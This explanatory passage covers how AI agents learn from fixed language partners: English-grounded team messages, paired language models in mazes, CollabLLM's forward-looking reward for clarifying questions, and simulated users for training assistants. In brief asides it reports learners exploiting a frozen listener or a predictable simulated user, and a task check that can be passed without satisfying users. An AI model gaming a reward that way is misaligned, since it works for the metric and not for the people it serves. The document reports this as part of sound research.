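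The first SIMA learned to read instructions from scratch, so it was limited to the vocabulary in its recordings. SIMA 2 started with English and many other languages from Gemini's training, and learned from human play how to act on what it was told. It could follow instructions in French or Mandarin although all its gameplay data was in English, and when told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one.

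Gemini can also do both jobs that people had in the playroom, proposing tasks for SIMA 2 and scoring its attempts. SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in an environment it had not trained in. The SIMA Team also had the agent improve itself in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced that model's successor, which adds sound and more advanced physics. People still contributed to SIMA 2's training. Their recorded play made up most of the data, and the team used human ratings to calibrate the reward models.

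## Teammates and simulated users as fixed-language partners

A large language model can stay with a learner throughout training, which people could not do for the playroom agents. Since about 2024, researchers have used such models to show how a good teammate talks and to simulate users who want an assistant's help. The agents learning to work in teams start with no language, while the assistants are already fluent and have to learn when to ask a question, offer information or continue with the task.

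### Team messages that people can read

Agents that learn to work as a team through reinforcement learning often exchange lists of numbers that mean nothing to anyone else. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, tied those lists to English. They first had teams of large language models play a task, and recorded what each model saw, did and said. They then trained small networks on the same task with the loss

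L = L_reward + λ · Σ [1 − cos(c, d)]

L_reward is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The agent's message c is a list of 256 numbers, and d is a list that represents the message a language model produced after the same observation and action. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a message with a cosine of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.2. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts. When the recordings contain no matching situation, only the reward shapes the message.

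To translate an agent's message, a program finds the recorded sentence whose numbers are most similar to the message's, such as "moving down from (0, 3)". The agents never write sentences themselves.

In one task, the agents hunted prey on a grid, seeing either the nearby squares or only the one they occupied. In a harder task, they had different roles in a search-and-rescue mission. Teams whose messages were tied to English hunted about as well as the best teams with invented signals and finished rescues in fewer steps than any invented-signal team, though each result comes from only three training runs.

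Li and colleagues then put two trained agents in a team with a language model they had never met. The table shows the average number of steps each team needed, so lower is better:

| Team | Hunting, seeing nearby squares | Hunting, seeing only their own square | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents only | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Language models only | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two trained agents and a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
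| Two agents with invented signals and a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two agents that can't communicate and a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The agents with readable messages clearly did better than the silent ones in the last two columns, but it is less clear that English was the reason. The agents with invented signals could still understand each other, though the language model couldn't understand them, and they needed slightly fewer steps in the rescue task. Each figure is an average of only 24 games, whose results varied a lot, and chance could explain all three differences between the third and fourth rows. The researchers suggest that in harder tasks the reward shifts messages away from English and towards whatever helps the team.

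The agents could also describe some situations for which they had no recorded example, provided the recordings covered most situations. On a larger grid, the researchers supplied recorded messages for only part of the possible situations, then compared the agents' messages in the rest with those a language model would produce. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 when the recordings covered 75% of situations and 0.30 when they covered half.

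Toquebiau and colleagues, whose taught teams did better than teams with invented signals in five tasks, trained their agents to produce actual words. Their loss has four parts:

L = β₁ · L_policy + β₂ · L_value + β₃ · L_caption + β₄ · L_match

The first two parts come from ordinary reinforcement learning and improve the agent's actions and its estimate of the team's future reward. L_caption is the usual −log p penalty on each word of the correct description, which a rule-based program supplies. L_match trains two networks, one that turns observations into vectors and one that does the same for descriptions. It raises the cosine between the vectors of an observation and its own description, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Training adjusts the weights on the four parts so that they all improve at a similar rate.

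In one version of the hunting task, agents that took the language lessons but sent no messages did better than silent agents without lessons. The lessons also helped agents that sent the program's perfect descriptions instead of their own. Learning to describe the prey's location apparently teaches a network to notice it. Agents that sent everything they saw, as raw numbers, did worse than those that sent descriptions, although their messages contained more information. The taught agents' own messages averaged 1.19 words.

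Toquebiau and colleagues also built a rival team based on Li and colleagues' idea, whose messages were lists of numbers close to those representing the correct descriptions. It generally beat the other teams with invented signals. But in a task where two agents had to find and stand on landmarks of the same colour, it did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate. With unfamiliar teammates, its performance fell about as much as that of a team whose signals had no tie to language. The test isn't fully fair, because Toquebiau and colleagues built this version to compare with their own method, but it suggests that messages numerically close to English may still not work like English words.

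The agents in both studies trained without a fluent partner answering them, though Li and colleagues plan to consult a language model during training. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) later compressed messages into a small set of symbols in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, and matched these symbols with human concepts using data from a language model. They wanted messages to be short, readable and useful for the task all at once, because methods usually sacrifice at least one of these qualities.

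### Fluent models that do worse in pairs

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shared language is enough for two copies of a large language model to work well together. They used 32 models and small mazes, each a 6 by 6 grid in which the shortest route from start to goal usually took seven to nine steps. Each model first solved mazes alone with a complete map, then alone with two maps that each hid about half the squares. Finally, two copies of the model received one partial map each and had to reach the goal through conversation within 50 turns, agreeing on every move.

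The second condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with someone. The score for a route is

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. A route that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

About half the models solved nearly every maze when given the complete map. Splitting the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third of them. Putting the models in pairs lowered almost all of their scores, and small models that had learned by copying larger ones often had the largest drops.

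Many pairs failed to establish what their words referred to. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 spoke good English, but one gave positions in the maze as row and column while the other used column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way.

A stronger partner helped most when it spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. A single opening message from o3, which explained a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares, greatly improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it. Bringing o3 in later helped less. When its partner had started vaguely, o3 tended to become vague too. Freezing a model therefore doesn't guarantee a steady teacher, because the model can still change how it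 talks within a conversation.

These were leading models of 2025, and the gap may be smaller now, since by 2026 the stronger models in the alien-rescue task could work out a code together. But models still seem to leave a lot unsaid. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) recorded how often agents built on two Google models, Gemini and Gemma, referred to a teammate's situation, intentions or commitments. Gemini did so in 87% of its reasoning but only 32% of its messages, and Gemma in 84% and 18%. Part of what these agents need to learn is probably when to speak, though they don't need to share every thought about a teammate.

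### Rewarding a good question

An ordinary user of an assistant knows what they want but may not say all of it. The assistant has abilities the user lacks, such as writing code quickly, but has to find out what the user wants. This partly reverses the roles in the 2016 proposal, because the fixed-language partner has the goal and the learner helps.

Developers often train assistants by rewarding one reply at a time, which can make a question look worthless because it doesn't solve anything yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead judged a reply by where the conversation was likely to go. Their learner was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that already spoke English. GPT-4o mini, which did not learn, played the user. Its instructions gave it a goal and told it to imitate typical users. For a reply m to a conversation h, the reward is

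MR(m) = E[R(h, m, f)]

where f is a possible continuation of the conversation and E is the average over simulated continuations. R scores the conversation as a whole:

R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement

A program or another model scores task success, for example by running the code. The length penalty grows with the total amount the user has to read and write, up to a limit of 1. A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

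Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to handle punctuation. Ignoring engagement, the reward is the chance that the code works minus a penalty for length. If the assistant writes code immediately, it works 30% of the time and the penalty is 0.2, so the reward is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If it asks a question first, nothing is solved yet and the penalty is 0.05, so the immediate reward is −0.05. But the question is the better reply when the reward is measured two rounds later. By then, code written immediately and corrected by the user works half the time, but the length penalty has doubled, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Code written after the question works 80% of the time with a total penalty of 0.3, so the reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

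In a real example of this kind, a model that rated helpfulness scored the reply with immediate code higher, while the forward-looking reward was much higher for the question. Wu and colleagues found that looking two rounds ahead gave a good balance between results and computation. They trained the learner to favor replies with higher rewards, then compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions.

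| Assistant | Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Correct mathematics answers | Engagement when editing documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained with a simulated user | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the model with instructions. The absolute gains in the table are two to four points, and most of the code and mathematics remained wrong. Engagement rose much more, but the reward included it directly.

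The trained assistant also asked more questions outside the tasks it had practised. Wu and colleagues gave it questions about short texts, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90%. If half of all questions are ambiguous, the trained assistant responds appropriately more often than the original. If only one in ten is, it does so 70% of the time and the original model 83% of the time. The two are equal when about a third are ambiguous, so whether this training helps depends on how often people's questions are ambiguous.

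What the trained assistant learned from a simulated user carried over to people, at least for writing. The best evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Among those who used the trained assistant, 57% gave their document a top rating, compared with 39% for the original model. Overall satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and people finished in 10.4% less time, though some complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

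### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, asked how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. All the simulated users came from one larger Qwen model. The basic one followed instructions to act like a person with a certain goal. The second began with a real person's opening message, and the third also had a personality, such as an impatient one. For the fourth, the researchers trained the model to predict what real users had written in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

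After each conversation of up to five rounds, two language models scored the assistant from 0 to 10. These judges knew the user's goal, while the assistant had only the conversation to go on. The researchers then tested the assistants in several ways. In the main test, 283 people wrote texts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. In a second test, WildBench, other language models compared answers to difficult requests from real users. The researchers also paired the assistants with simulated users, including one trained on newer conversations that none of the assistants had met. The last two columns rescale the judges' scores to a maximum of 100:

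| Simulated user in training | Wins over the untrained assistant, people judging | Wins over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Score with the basic role-played user | Score with the unfamiliar user based on human messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real first message | not tested | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
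| Role-play with personalities | not tested | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Trained on human messages | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

People saw no difference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with basic role-play. They preferred the assistant trained with the human-based user to both, but only about 58% of the time. WildBench shows a larger advantage, but the study with people is the fairer test because WildBench's requests also come from WildChat, so they probably suit an assistant that practised with an imitation of WildChat users.

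The last two columns help explain the result. The assistants from the first and last kinds of training did equally well with the basic role-played user, but the one trained on basic role-play fell almost ten points behind with the unfamiliar user. It had learned habits that worked with one partner, much like the speakers that exploited a frozen listener. Suh and colleagues think the role-played user is too predictable. Real users skip steps and rephrase things confusingly, so an assistant that has only met tidy requests faces situations it never practised.

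Using a newer model with more than twice as many parameters to role-play the user did not produce a significantly better assistant. Larger simulated users did help when the researchers trained them on human messages. Assistants that practiced with users of 7 or 14 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 68% of the time, compared with 75% for those that practiced with a 32-billion-parameter user.

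Training mostly changed how the assistant dealt with the user. Even with the human-based user, it became clearer and more specific but not significantly better at getting numbers or code right. One would expect this if the learner already has its knowledge and picks up only better habits of conversation.

The failure of basic role-play seems to conflict with the results of *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-played user, yet real users liked its assistant. But *CollabLLM* used a larger assistant, rewarded each reply for its likely consequences, and had the assistant practise on document editing, a task close to the one its human participants did. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

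### Patience and predictability

An assistant trained with a simulated user who answers every question can learn to ask too many. Suppose a question raises the chance of finishing a task from 60% to 80%, but 30% of real users give up when asked. An assistant that asks then succeeds 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the time, compared with 60% if it doesn't ask. Training with a simulated user who never gives up would still reward the question. *CollabLLM* penalizes long conversations, but this penalty doesn't represent users who leave.

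Simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users act as customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served everyone. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated users typically gave all their details at once, while people might begin by saying only that they needed help with a return. When things went wrong, people were more likely than simulated users to blame the agent.

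The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most general-purpose models as customers, completing up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely simulated users resemble people, from 0 to 100, by combining behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent. The best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. In a small test, instructions based on these findings made one simulated user more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score.

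The people in this study were also acting. They were paid participants with an invented problem, and customers whose own flights had been cancelled might be even less patient.

The program that checked the tasks also caused problems. It compared the final state of a database with the expected one, which can be done without reading the conversation. People considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. Some people may not have known what the database should contain, but an agent trained with this check as its only reward would learn little about whether its users were satisfied.

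Simulated users can make an agent look worse on some tasks and better on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50%. The agent averaged 45.2% with people in the United States. With them, it succeeded in 31% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39% of attempts at the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of this pattern may come from sorting the tasks on only five attempts, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes.

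The agent's success rate also differed between dialect groups. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, about the same as in simulation, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An assistant that trains with a typical simulated user might therefore learn to serve some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the model that played the customer could change the success rate by nearly nine points.

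One remedy is to train the simulated user on what people write, as Suh and colleagues did. They followed Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), whose *Flipping the Dialogue* introduced UserLM-8b, a user model trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Its opening messages were as varied as those of real users, and it revealed its goal more gradually than an assistant model playing the user. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider this a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance, but a lower score isn't evidence of realism by itself, since a simulated user that explained its problem badly would also lower the score.

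UserLM-8b did poorly at simulating a customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Its similarity score was 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models in their main comparison, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Because it was trained to imitate people chatting with ChatGPT, it may not have learned how to act as a customer returning a purchase. Training on human messages seems to help most when the messages come from the kind of conversation the assistant will have.

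There is also evidence that simulated users can be convincing. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), giving them profiles of particular users made their messages more like those users' own and brought their assessments of assistants closer to people's. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared records of real and simulated users working with coding agents and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that the difference could be due to chance. Users of coding agents may be easier to simulate than others, because people often give programming tools brief instructions with little small talk. A simulated user that looks real could also still reward different behaviour than a real user would, and only testing the trained assistant with people would reveal this.

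Tests with people can be smaller than the simulations. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.
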